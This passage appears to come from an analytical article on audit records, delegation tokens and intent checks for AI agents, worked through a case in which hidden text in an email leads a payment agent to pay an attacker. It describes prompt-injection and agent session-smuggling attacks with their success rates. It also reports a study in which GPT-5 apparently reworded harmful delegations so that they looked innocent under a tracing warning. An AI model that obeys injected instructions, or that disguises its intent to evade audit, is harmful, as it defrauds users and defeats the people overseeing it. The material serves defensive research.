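Two different histories have produced the same log, so no method of analysis can always recover the true history from the log, even with more data of the same kind. Statisticians would call the true history non-identifiable.

The proof is correct but depends almost entirely on its assumption that the recorded attributes don't encode the delegation. Real logs often contain clues to the delegation. If d₁ gave no access to Slack, for example, it can't cover the Slack post. A log that kept the identifier of the token used for each action could show which delegation covered it, and the nested tokens of OAuth Token Exchange would narrow down the possibilities. The result is therefore best read as a warning about logs that contain only a user, a tool and a time. Many company logs are like this, and when a person has one agent working on two tasks at once, the tasks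 can look like a single task in the log.

It also explains why tracing tools for ordinary software don't solve the problem. They record which step caused which, but one delegation can cover steps with no causal link, such as two parallel searches. One step can also cause another that runs under a different delegation, as when Alice's main agent hands over to the sub-agent with a new token. Mishra and Sharad therefore keep two graphs, one for authority and one for execution. Surapani and colleagues also keep two similar graphs, but their second tracks content instead of execution. An execution graph would show that the agent read the email before it paid, but not that the account number came from the email.

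### Attaching the delegation when the agent acts

If the log can't supply the missing assignment later, something has to write it down at the time. Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for a system that can do this:

- **Persistent context:** every event carries the identifier of the delegation it ran under.
- **Separate structures:** the records keep authority apart from causal order, so a delegation can span several traces and a trace can contain several delegations.
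- **Lineage:** when an agent creates a sub-agent or passes on authority, the record links the new delegation to the old one, so that one query can return everything done under Alice's grant.
- **Common vocabulary:** different tools' actions appear in the same terms, with at least "read", "write", "share" and "invoke".

A gateway puts these into practice. When Alice makes her grant, the gateway creates an identifier and ties it to her authenticated identity and the time of issue. It then attaches the identifier to every tool call made under the grant, including calls by sub-agents, and translates each tool's terms into the common vocabulary. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records the delegation as unknown, because an empty field could mean either that no delegation existed or that someone failed to record it.

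The gateway, not the agent, has to issue the identifier. Developers could easily add a "delegation_id" field to existing logs, but if any program could fill it in, a compromised agent could enter the identifier of a harmless task. Mishra and Sharad treat anything the agent adds, such as a description of its task, as an untrusted hint.

The evaluation simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. One set of tasks used parallel reads across several tools, another used several cooperating agents, and a third involved many retries. It compared three ways of reconstructing delegations from ordinary logs: grouping events by trace, grouping them by time window, and combining traces, time, user, agent and tool, which is much like what security teams do today. The table gives the median share of a delegation's events that each method found, with the 5th percentile in brackets to show how badly the method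 did on the hardest delegations.

| Tasks | Trace only | Time window | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parallel reads | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
| Cooperating agents | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Many retries | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

Grouping by trace fails badly because these delegations fall into many unconnected pieces, with a median of 35 for parallel reads and 55 for retries. The combined method scores 100%, but this measure only penalises missed events, so a method that put the whole day's events in one group would score the same. The combined method did worst on a separate measure of how many groupings were consistent with the evidence, with medians between 1,107 and 107,718.

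The paper's discussion attributes the 79% to the combined method and a median of 10,856 possible groupings to the trace method, but its results table attributes both figures to the time window. The gateway scored perfectly because its identifiers were also used as the correct answers, as Mishra and Sharad acknowledge. That score covers only calls that passed through the gateway, which were about 80% of the calls in the simulation. If an agent pays through Alice's saved bank login, the gateway has no record of the payment.

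The gateway appears to add little overhead. In a small test with real tool calls, it added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. An investigator's query needed 1 to 3 operations instead of 6 to 14. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead in large deployments.

The gateway would show that Alice's payment belonged to her invoice grant and not to another task she had given the agent that day. It would show this even if an attacker had influenced the agent. Mishra and Sharad deliberately limit their system to identifying the authority for an action and leave intent, error and manipulation to other methods.

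### Four kinds of record for several organisations

A gateway at Alice's company can't see inside the bank. Kühlewind and Birkholz, of Ericsson and the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, address this in their Internet-Draft of 7 September 2026. Each participant records its own part, and the records share enough information for an auditor to join them up later. The draft proposes four types:

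- **Interaction records** contain what passed between people and agents, such as prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. They can also cover conversations between agents.
- **Action records** describe a tool call or other operation at the point where it took effect.
- **Delegation records** name who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- **Authorisation transition records** show changes in permission over time, including approvals, narrowing, cancellation and expiry.

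The last type of record exists because an agent's permissions can change several times during a long task. An auditor who replays the recorded changes in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any minute. If Alice had cancelled her grant at 14:30 and the bank had still paid at 14:32, these records would show it.

An audit context sent with each request, in the token or in the headers of a web request, connects the records. It identifies the whole workflow, the preceding event, the current actor and the person the actor represents. No central computer has to observe every event and match up the records.

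Alice's payment might produce the following records. The identifiers and times are invented, apart from the 14:32 payment.

| Record | Time | Who observed the event | Preceding event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-001 | 13:05 | Alice's software | None | Alice asks the agent to pay supplier invoices |
| auth-001 | 13:06 | Authorisation server | int-001 | Alice's approval adds payments of up to 5,000 euros until 18:00 |
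| act-001 | 14:30 | Mail server | int-001 | The invoice agent opens an email |
| del-001 | 14:31 | Invoice agent and authorisation server | act-001 | The invoice agent gives the payment sub-agent authority to pay |
| act-002 | 14:32 | Bank | del-001 | The bank transfers 4,800 euros |

Adapted from the draft's sample, the bank's record would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-002",
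  "trace_id": "trace-invoices-1102",
  "parent_id": "del-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-02T14:32:00+01:00",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "payment-subagent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "alice" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "bank",
    "operation": "transfer"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["alice", "invoice-agent", "payment-subagent"],
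  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["pay-supplier-invoice-max-5000-eur"],
    "expires_at": "2026-11-02T18:00:00+01:00"
  }
}
```

An investigator can follow "parent_id" from the payment back to the handover, then to the email, and then to Alice's request. The ordinary payment log recorded only the payment. The sample format has no field for the payee's account, which is the detail people are most likely to dispute, so a version for payments would have to add one. The draft's field names are placeholders, and its structure allows additions.

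The reference from the handover to the email shows only that one event followed another in the same workflow. If the agent's own software fills in the reference, a compromised agent could point to a different email. Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent can't be trusted, so tools and services are supposed to record the request they received, not the agent's description of it. The mail server's entry then shows what the agent opened, and the bank's entry shows what the agent asked for.

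One gap between this draft and Mishra and Sharad's result is that the delegation chain in the sample record is a list of names, so two separate grants from Alice to the invoice agent within one workflow would produce the same list. The draft describes a planned link between each action record and the token that authorised the action, which would remove the ambiguity as long as the two grants had different tokens.

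### Attestation and transparency logs

Linked records are only useful if an auditor can rely on them. The draft offers two protections, which organisations can use separately or together.

The first is remote attestation, evidence about the computer that produced a record. The computer reports which software it was running and how it was configured, and a separate verifier compares the report with known good values. Alice's company could use this to show the bank that its recording software was unmodified at 14:31. Attestation can also be as weak as a statement that a program signs about itself, so an auditor has to check who made the statement and what it covers. Attestation would not expose the tampered invoice, and neither would the model hash that Ramil and colleagues propose.

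The second protection is a transparency log, which accepts new entries but makes it evident if anyone changes or removes an old one. In a simple version, each new record rᵢ goes into a hash together with the previous hash:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

If someone later changes record 40, c₄₀ and every hash after it also change. Anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can detect this. The log also issues a receipt for each entry, so Alice's company could prove that a record existed by a certain time.

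An operator who controls the log could still change it, recalculate every hash and sign the new version. Outsiders can guard against this by keeping copies of the latest hash. *EP Architecture* concerns the same weakness, and Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway meant to address it. The gateway sends fingerprints of its logs to a transparency log, where separately administered witnesses can detect rewritten or shortened histories. The logs stay with the customer. The gateway also records refused actions, with the policy behind each decision and the names of both the person and the agent. Traefik planned to release it by 30 September 2026, and the claims about it are the company's own.

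A transparency log protects a record only after it is registered. If the company registered a false record at 14:33, the log would preserve the false version. Records that an organisation registers immediately are therefore better evidence than those it registers after a customer complains. Kühlewind and Birkholz want organisations to register important records before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as a network connection allows.

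A simpler arrangement than an outside audit store is for each agent's operator to keep its own store and send copies to the other side during the conversation. If a company's agent sends a request to a bank's agent, for example, both the company and the bank hold a copy, so neither can easily change the record alone. But each operator controls its own agent's store, so this arrangement requires more trust than an outside store would.

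The draft lists three cases it doesn't solve. One is a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. If the bank kept no record of the transfer, the company's records could show that its sub-agent had requested the transfer, but not what the bank did with the request. Another is collusion among the operators of all the roles, since nobody would be left to contradict them. The third is a misaligned model, meaning one that doesn't pursue the goals its users want, because good records can show an auditor what an agent did but don't make it behave better.

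### From a declined request to a session in San Francisco

The draft is another individual proposal, due to expire on 11 March 2027. In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for an exploratory session (a "Birds of a Feather" session) on the subject in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that agents acting across several services and organisations create serious problems for auditing. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

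The IETF held an exploratory session in November at IETF 127, its meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allotted 90 minutes and excluded presentations of draft solutions. Speakers were to present use cases from consumers, cloud providers and people who audit audio and text, before half an hour of open discussion on the scope and charter of a possible working group. Such a session can't adopt a standard or approve a charter by itself, so it didn't change the draft's status.

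NIST is still looking for baseline requirements for trust in agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. For now, companies that want independent records have to either agree on formats with their partners or buy a product and hope that later standards support it.

### Telling a model that someone will trace it

Records might also deter bad behaviour, as they sometimes do with people. In September 2026, Ying, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Delegated Misalignment* with pairs of agents. In each of 49 tasks, a delegating agent received a harmful request, such as to write a scanning program for use in attacks on other people's networks, and could pass work to a second agent. In one version, the delegating agent's instructions warned that the system would log every action of the second agent and trace it back, and that the delegating agent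 would be responsible for any violations.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, a paragraph of text cut the number of tasks that the first agent passed on with the harmful purpose intact from 32 of 49 (65.31%) to 3 (6.12%). The first agent refused 20 tasks outright, up from 5, and the second agent fully carried out 11, down from 38.

GPT-5 reacted differently to the warning. It still openly passed on a harmful purpose in only one task, but it refused 10 tasks instead of 14, and the second agent fully carried out 26 instead of 18. Ying and colleagues think GPT-5 tried harder to make its instructions look harmless, which made the second agent less likely to object.

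The experiment didn't directly test that interpretation of the results. The model may have divided the work into smaller, more innocent-looking steps without aiming to hide the purpose. Chance could also explain part of the difference of eight tasks out of 49. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which instructions were harmful and which tasks the agents completed.

Even so, the GPT-5 result supports recording effects separately from instructions. An auditor who read only the first agent's instructions would have found one openly harmful handover out of 49, even though the second agent fully carried out more than half of the tasks. An agent's wording in a delegation record can mislead, intentionally or not.

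The experiment is weak evidence about whether tracing would have stopped the payment to the attacker, because the harmful requests came directly from the user and nobody planted instructions in the material the agents read. A manipulated agent may have no reason to think it is doing anything wrong, so a warning about responsibility might not affect it. A company should therefore keep records mainly to trace actions afterwards, and should test each model before relying on any deterrent effect.

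### What the records reveal about people

A record that connects Alice's instruction to every later action helps an investigator, but it also helps anyone who wants to know what Alice is doing. Flanagan (2026) raised this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* in December, after the IETF meeting. She agrees that identifying agents can help to determine liability, but she worries that shared identifiers would let different services combine what they know about the same person.

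Companies already track people across websites, but an agent's records could reveal much more. Flanagan points out that a website visit shows that someone looked at flights. Her instructions to an agent might show that she needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview her employer doesn't know about. The airline needs very little of this to sell her a ticket. Flanagan's other examples include a person with a disability who uses an agent to navigate websites and someone looking for affordable housing.

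She also questions whether a service always needs to know who the person is. A bank or shop can check that an agent has authority for an action without necessarily learning who granted it. A token that proves "the holder may spend up to 50 euros" might be enough for a small purchase, and the service would need a name only if a dispute arose later.

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede much of this. They warn that the audit context reveals a workflow's size, how its steps connect and who took part in earlier steps. They also warn that companies already use similar data from monitoring systems to profile accounts, and they suggest several protections.

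One way to keep private content out of a transparency log is to register only a hash of it. The log would contain a fingerprint of Alice's conversation with her agent, and the conversation itself would stay on her company's servers. In a dispute, the company could give the text to an auditor, who would check that it matched the fingerprint. If the company had deleted the text, the fingerprint would prove only that some record had existed. Hashes also protect short content poorly, because someone can hash every plausible account number and look for a match, unless the software mixes in a random value first. As the draft acknowledges, registration also reveals when an interaction took place.

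Another option is to give each service a different identifier for the same person or workflow, called a pairwise identifier. The airline would know Alice's workflow by one code and the hotel by another, so they couldn't combine their records by comparing codes. But an investigator wants to combine those records, so someone has to keep a list of which codes belong together. The draft suggests something similar at the boundary between organisations, where an opaque code could replace the list of earlier participants and only the originating side would know its meaning. The bank would then depend on Alice's company to explain the code, which brings back some of the trust that independent records were supposed to make unnecessary.

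Encrypting the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it avoids this to some extent. The encrypted identifier travels with the payment, so the bank stores a value it can't use for tracking, and the auditor can still connect the records when there is a dispute. This seems the best of the three for payments between companies, which could name an auditor in their contract. It is harder to use for consumer payments, because someone would have to choose an auditor that the shopper, the shop and the agent's vendor all trust, and that auditor could read a great deal about people's lives.

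The company could also collect less. Mishra and Sharad's gateway records who did what to which resource without reading prompts or content. This protects Alice's privacy better than a full transcript, but the record would show only that the agent had opened an email and made a payment. The hidden line would be preserved only in the email, so the company would have to keep the original and not just the visible text.

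## Whether a valid delegation chain can reveal manipulation

The delegation chain is the main evidence the payment sub-agent and the bank have when they decide whether to pay. If checking it could expose the attacker's influence, they could refuse the payment before the money left.

Dalugoda presents HDP, the signed token that travels with a task, as a step towards revealing manipulation. Agents have "no runtime signal to distinguish a legitimate delegated instruction from an injected one", Dalugoda writes, so they can mistake an injection for an order from another agent. HDP is meant to fix this with a record that leads back to a person, which each agent can verify before it obeys. Mishra and Sharad claim much less for their gateway, which they call "not an intent verifier". If a malicious document leads an agent to make a call nobody wanted, the gateway still assigns the call to the delegation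 that was active at the time.

These claims mostly answer different questions. Dalugoda asks whether an instruction traces back to a person's grant, and Mishra and Sharad ask which grant an action ran under. Both claims can be true, because an attacker's instruction may not trace back to any grant, or it may reach an agent that already has one.

Dalugoda treats an action without a valid token as a sign of an unauthorised or injected instruction, whereas Mishra and Sharad's gateway only marks such a call as unknown. Marking it as unknown is safer for now, because so few deployed agents sign their requests. But a company that requires a token for every payment could reasonably treat a missing one as a warning.

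Dalugoda's opening claim is also broader than the paper's later security analysis, where Dalugoda concedes that some injections leave the chain valid. Whether the chain helps reveal manipulation depends on how the attacker gets in. The table shows the results of applying HDP's seven checks, and the bank's own check of the limit and deadline, to four versions of the attack on Alice.

| Check | Unsigned message | Stolen token, used in another session | Agent redirected by hidden text | Honest sub-agent obeying that agent |
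|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and expiry | No token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Root signature | No token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hop sequence, signatures and number | No token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Session | No token | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Bank's limit and deadline | Not reached | Not reached | Pass | Pass |
| Outcome | Refused | Refused | Paid | Paid |

### An unsigned message

Suppose the attacker writes to the payment sub-agent directly, poses as Alice's main agent and orders a transfer. The message has no token, so the sub-agent's software discards the order. If the attacker forges a token, its root signature fails verification, because only the issuer has the private key. Adding a false hop to a genuine token fails for the same reason. In this case the chain does supply the signal that Dalugoda finds missing.

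The signature check works only if ordinary software does it, because a model might believe a message that merely claims to have a valid signature. The check also covers only messages that arrive as orders. Alice's agent has to read suppliers' emails, and no supplier attaches an HDP token to an invoice, so the attacker can put the same words in a document, where nobody expects a signature.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system of six agents to analyse financial documents and tested it against 14 types of attack, with 50 different texts for each type. They ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate of the three. When the agents' only protection was written instructions to reject unauthorised requests, attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks through documents and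 other tool results succeeded 43% of the time. Requiring a signature and a record of origin for every message between agents cut the success rate of message attacks to 2.8%, but the rate for attacks through tool results stayed at 43%.

Newer models would probably resist more of these attacks than the old ones tested, but the contrast should still hold because signing a message doesn't change what its sender has read. The 2.8% is harder to accept because one of the message attacks is "response poisoning", in which a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output. The agent would normally sign that output like any other, and the recipient would accept it. Paul and Nandy are right that injected text can't forge a signature, but a compromised agent doesn't need to forge its own. Their result is good evidence that signatures stop impostors, but weak evidence that they stop agents an attacker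 has already redirected.

### A stolen token

HDP's tokens are signed but not encrypted, so anyone who intercepts one can read it and present a copy. Suppose a thief copies Alice's token at 14:00. By 18:30 the copy has expired, and the verifier rejects it. If the thief presents it at 15:00 in a different session, the unaltered copy passes every check until the last, when the verifier rejects it because the session identifier doesn't match.

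If the thief can use the copy in the original session before 18:00, all seven checks pass, as Dalugoda acknowledges, because none of them establishes who is presenting the token. The gateway in *AgentCap* does compare the presenting agent's identity with the one in the token, and a bank could also demand the proof of key possession that Reece's draft calls for. Better token design can therefore largely solve the problem of stolen tokens, but a redirected agent still has its own key and can give any proof the bank asks for.

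### An agent redirected by hidden text

Now suppose the main agent reads the tampered email and makes the payment itself. Its token is genuine, current and unaltered. Before paying, it adds a hop with the summary "pay supplier invoice, 4,800 euros". The issuer signs the hop, the session matches, and the amount is below the limit, so every check passes.

The reason is visible in what the verifier takes as input. If t is the token, K the issuer's public key, s the current session and n the time, verification computes

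V(t, K, s, n) = valid or invalid.

The email is not one of the four inputs, so it can affect the result only by changing the token, and the only part of the token it can influence is the hop that the agent writes. The issuer signs that hop whatever its summary contains. The signature proves that nobody changed the summary afterwards, but it doesn't show why the agent wrote it.

Dalugoda describes the undetectable case as a "sophisticated" injection that makes a legitimate agent record a misleading summary. The attack on Alice doesn't need to be that sophisticated, because the agent would also write "Pay supplier invoice" for an honest payment. If the summary had to include the account number, it would be accurate, and an auditor could expose the fraud by comparing the number with the supplier register. The valid signatures would only help to show when the number entered the chain.

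Mishra and Sharad's gateway would also attribute the payment to Alice's invoice delegation, which correctly identifies the authority the agent used but does not establish why it made the payment.

### An honest sub-agent

In the original version of Alice's case, the main agent delegates the payment by signing a narrower grant to the payment sub-agent, for one payment of 4,800 euros to a stated account. The sub-agent has never seen the email. It receives the order from the agent that usually instructs it, verifies the chain back to Alice, confirms that the scope has narrowed, and pays.

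An investigator who examined only the sub-agent would find nothing wrong with it, because its context window contains no instructions from an outside party, only a signed order from the main agent. The investigator might conclude that there was no manipulation. The delegation chain helps here because it identifies the main agent as the one whose inputs to examine next.

But the signature also made the fraud easier to accept, because the account number from an outside email reached the sub-agent as part of an authenticated order from inside the company. The more an agent relies on signatures to decide what to trust, the more an attacker gains by redirecting an agent that can sign.

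Requiring an explanation at each handover doesn't reveal manipulation. In the worked example in *AIP*, a person asks a main agent to research a topic, and the main agent delegates to a specialist that uses a search tool. The verifier checks the signatures, scope, budget, expiry and number of handovers, and that the field for the delegation's context isn't empty. A manipulated agent can also fill in that field.

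### Manipulation that passes between agents

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated something close to this in October 2025. In an attack it calls agent session smuggling, a malicious agent receives a request from another agent and slips extra instructions into the conversation before giving its final answer. Unlike a doctored invoice, the malicious agent can adapt over several turns. In the team's test, a user's financial assistant communicated with a malicious research assistant run by someone else. eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* reports that the team built the test with Google's Agent Development Kit and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents from different organisations can communicate.

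In one demonstration, the user asked for market news, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. The research assistant replied with a series of apparently harmless questions and obtained the user's chat history, the financial assistant's instructions and a description of its tools. In the other, the research assistant supplied the news but also got the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only the news summary.

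The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gave no success rate and had not seen the attack in use. It recommends that agents present cryptographically signed descriptions of themselves, called agent cards, which would prevent one agent from posing as another. It also states that signed cards don't stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent.

*Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, attributes the purchase partly to a lack of attenuation. Kolhe works on AI agents at the identity company Okta. According to the article, the research agent inherited access to the financial assistant's purchasing tool, and a narrower token would have made its request fail. Unit 42's account doesn't support this. The financial assistant made the purchase itself, with a tool it was supposed to have, so narrowing the research agent's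 token would not have prevented it. Removing the financial assistant's permission to trade while it fetched the news would have worked, but that would restrict the agent the user trusted.

The financial assistant's log recorded the four extra steps between the request and the reply, including the purchase, although Kolhe also writes that attacks of this kind leave no audit trail. A reader would have learned far more about the cause from that log than from a signed chain that correctly led from the user to the financial assistant.

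Agents can also influence one another by other routes. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that a remote agent's card can contain instructions, which the model reads when choosing whom to delegate to. Kolhe describes a September 2025 finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that one manipulated coding assistant could change another's configuration, so that the second ran the attacker's code the next time someone used it. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that agents with few permissions in ServiceNow's Now Assist could enlist agents with more. In the last two cases, the agent that finally acts may do so under its own valid grant, and the link back to the attacker is a file or conversation that no delegation token records.

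Results on how readily manipulation spreads vary considerably. In Paul and Nandy's system, attacks that used the coordinating agent to turn a local compromise into a wider one succeeded 28% of the time. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reported less success. In a group chat of agents, attempts to extract a secret mostly failed, and when one agent did reveal it, the two others didn't repeat it. In a system built on A2A, an attack failed in all 5 trials, but it succeeded in 3 of 5 when the attacker could repeat the same prompt up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the results suggest that one failed attempt is weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker who keeps trying.

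### Putting the purpose in the token

If a chain of names and permissions doesn't reveal manipulation, one fix is to add what Alice wanted. HDP does this in a simple way, by having the root signature cover a plain-language statement of her intention. The main agent can't change her request without detection, and every later agent can read the original.

This would expose an attack that strayed far from the task. If the sub-agent received an order to forward Alice's mailbox, it could see that she had asked for invoice payments. Her words wouldn't expose the false payment, because paying 4,800 euros on an invoice matches what she asked for. They also help only if other software compares them with the request, because HDP doesn't.

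Several token formats include a purpose but don't require the agent's action to be compared with it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, lets each step in the chain include a description of its purpose. Its seven rules for validating a chain cover matters such as the order of the steps, trusted issuers and shrinking scopes, but none explicitly compares the purpose with the action. A token in *AgentCap* contains a signed declaration of intent, but the conditions for deriving a new token from an old one don't mention that intent. In both designs, the purpose is mainly a statement for someone to read.

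Muruaga's APC lets software enforce the purpose. The purpose declared at the start of a session lists the types of action and resources the task needs, and what is off limits. The gateway checks each call against these lists and can either refuse calls that don't match or flag them and let them through. In the AgentDojo tests, where the software inserted the attacker's call directly, this check cut the success rate of attempts to alter things such as calendars and scheduled payments from 90.5% to 12.1%, and of attempts to delete things from 38.6% to 4.0%.

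An email can't change these lists, so this is the most robust of the purpose checks, but it is also coarse. Muruaga expressly excludes the case of a compromised agent that chooses badly within its scope and declared purpose, and paying the wrong account is such a choice.

A token can be tied more tightly to a plan if the user's concrete task is itself the authorisation, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes. For example, a user might ask an agent to transfer a quarter of the balance at one bank to another. The amount depends on the balance, so no fixed scope can express it, and today's systems grant broader authority than the task requires. Under the proposal, the agent would receive only the permissions needed to carry out the task faithfully, and none would remain afterwards.

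This seems a clear improvement for the bank transfer, because the user has named both banks and the balance comes from one of them. But Alice hasn't given an account number, so a plan that takes it from the email could still pay the attacker, as could happen with CaMeL's fixed programs.

Naming the exact payment in the token has the same weakness if the agent supplies the details. Surapani and colleagues mention Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that adds structured details about a single transaction. A token could then permit only one payment of 4,800 euros to one account. But Alice's main agent would request this token after reading the email, so the authorisation server would issue a precise, correctly signed permission to pay the attacker. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the unsolved problem is how to connect a plain-language task, a series of agent decisions and a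 final action in a form that software can enforce, rather than the token format.

### Who compares the request with the instruction

Fixed lists miss differences in meaning, so some designers want to use a model to check whether a request fits the task. The result then depends on the model's input, including anything an attacker can add to it.

Unit 42 proposes "context grounding", in which the agent that opens a conversation records what the user asked for and keeps checking whether the other agent's instructions still concern that subject. If they don't, it ends the conversation. This should catch an instruction to buy stock during a request for news. A separate checker is safer than the agent's own model, which would make the comparison with the attacker's messages in its context window.

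*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a classifier interprets the user's request. The classifier reads only that request, taken from the trusted conversation, so an email can't influence its interpretation. The system removes anything that existing permissions don't allow and stores the rest in a record on the server. Software then uses this record to limit which tools the model can see and what effects a proposed action can have. The classifier can still misunderstand Alice, and the system deliberately defines intent by her request rather than her state of mind, which no software can observe.

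*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for whether groups of agents stay within their authorisation, uses a checker at a later stage to compare the details of a pending call with the authorised scope. Simple rules settle the easy cases, and a separate model judges the others. If that model fails, the system sensibly treats the result as uncertain and doesn't count it as permission. But the model reads call details that may come from an attacker. Its narrow job limits how an attacker could manipulate it but doesn't remove the risk.

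*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests using an outside verifier when an agent can't judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. The verifier would review a proposed handover before the agent transferred any permissions. In Alice's case, the benefit would depend on whether the verifier had its own information about suppliers. If it saw only the main agent's proposal, it would be no better able to detect the manipulation than the honest sub-agent.

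*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) provides some of the few measurements of how well a separate checker works. In this design for American federal agencies, a central service must approve every handover. The service first searches the subtask's description for suspicious words, then uses a small language model to check whether the subtask contradicts the user's original goal. If the model finds a contradiction but the description contains ordinary office words such as "verify" and nothing suspicious, the service overrides the model. This reduces false alarms, but it can also let through a subtask that does contradict the user's goal if its description is worded harmlessly.

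The off-the-shelf model detected 1.7% of malicious subtasks. After training on 190 examples from government work, it detected 88.3%. The intent check caught only 3 of 23 attacks (13%) that had been carefully reworded to sound innocent. Patil describes the service as immune to prompt injection because it never treats text as instructions. That may well be right, but the result for reworded attacks shows that an attacker can deceive a checker without being able to instruct it.

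Patil, who designed both the system and its benchmark, reports that the whole system stopped all 150 attacks among the benchmark's 516 scenarios and wrongly blocked none of the harmless tasks. Two simpler checks, on which functions an agent calls and what type of output it produces, stopped all 150 attacks without the intent check, so the benchmark contains no attack that only an understanding of intent could stop. Alice's payment would be such an attack, because the function is permitted and its output is normal.

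Mishra and Sharad offer a more modest signal that doesn't require judging meaning. Their records show which kinds of tools, actions and data an agent has used under a delegation, and software can flag a new kind if nobody has widened the grant. In their example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts details in a large chat channel. The software would flag the last two steps. Mishra and Sharad stress that this marks a change for review and doesn't identify an injection, since an agent may have good reasons to use other tools or data. Alice's agent wouldn't trigger the signal, because it reads emails and pays invoices all afternoon.

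Patil also argues that no fixed procedure can check intent perfectly, and lists eight descriptions that fit both a proper task and an abuse. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean community support or selling the data to insurers. Patil uses these descriptions to justify a probabilistic checker, but they support a stronger conclusion. If an honest and a dishonest request use the same words, no checker, probabilistic or not, can tell them apart from the words alone. An order to pay 4,800 euros to a certain account reads the same in both cases, so the sub-agent's software would need information from elsewhere, such as the supplier register, to tell which it had received.

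## Whether approval by the person restores the link

Alice herself might be able to tell a genuine order from a manipulated one, so her company could require her to approve each payment just before the bank makes it. Supporters argue that a fresh approval makes the payment hers, whatever happened inside the agent. A manager who signs a cheque written by an assistant has ordered that payment, even if a swindler talked the assistant into writing it. Likewise, Alice's signature on a transfer to a particular account covers that transfer, whereas her original grant covered only supplier invoices in general.

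This is a good argument about authority, and it doesn't require anyone to detect the injection. It doesn't change what caused the payment, because the attacker still supplied the account number, and the law may treat the approval differently from either authority or cause. Even as an argument about authority, it assumes that Alice sees the actual payment, understands what she is agreeing to, and pays attention when she agrees.

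### What the person signs in Google's payment protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents buy things with a record of the user's consent. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely instead on mandates, signed statements of what the user has authorised.

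Suppose Alice asks a shopping agent to buy an office printer and stays at her desk. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, sets out roughly these steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a checkout, a signed record of the items and prices.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what Alice is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers how she pays for it. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, so nobody can use them for a different basket.
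3. The agent sends the drafts to a trusted surface, a screen whose job is to obtain the user's informed consent. Alice reviews the purchase there, and her approval triggers the signatures.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential for this purchase. The card network may check the mandate too.
5. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it issued, and its payment processor checks that the credential fits that checkout.

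Verifiers may accept a signature made with Alice's own key or one from an agent provider on a list of trusted companies. If the provider signs, the evidence of Alice's consent is partly that company's claim that she consented.

Alice can also leave the agent to buy something in her absence. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants the agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than 1,000 dollars. The agent must first repeat back its understanding of the request. By confirming this, for example with a fingerprint, the user authorises "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished basket. The open mandates also include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them.

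| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The finished basket and its payment | Conditions, such as a price limit |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user, or a trusted provider | The agent, with the key named in the open mandates |
| What the shop checks | The signature and the match with its own checkout | The same, and whether the basket meets the conditions |
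| What the wallet and any card network check | The signature on the payment | The same, and whether the payment meets the conditions |

The user provides a fresh signature on the act only in the version where they are present. In the other version, the user's last decision is about the conditions, which work like the advance limits on Alice's invoice agent. A manipulated agent can still make a bad choice that meets those conditions. Under the documentation, the shop may call the user back to confirm if it is unsure what they want, but it doesn't have to.

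In a dispute, the parties can check the mandates and receipts against each other. The specification says these records serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", but it leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) criticises the protocol for not helping when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

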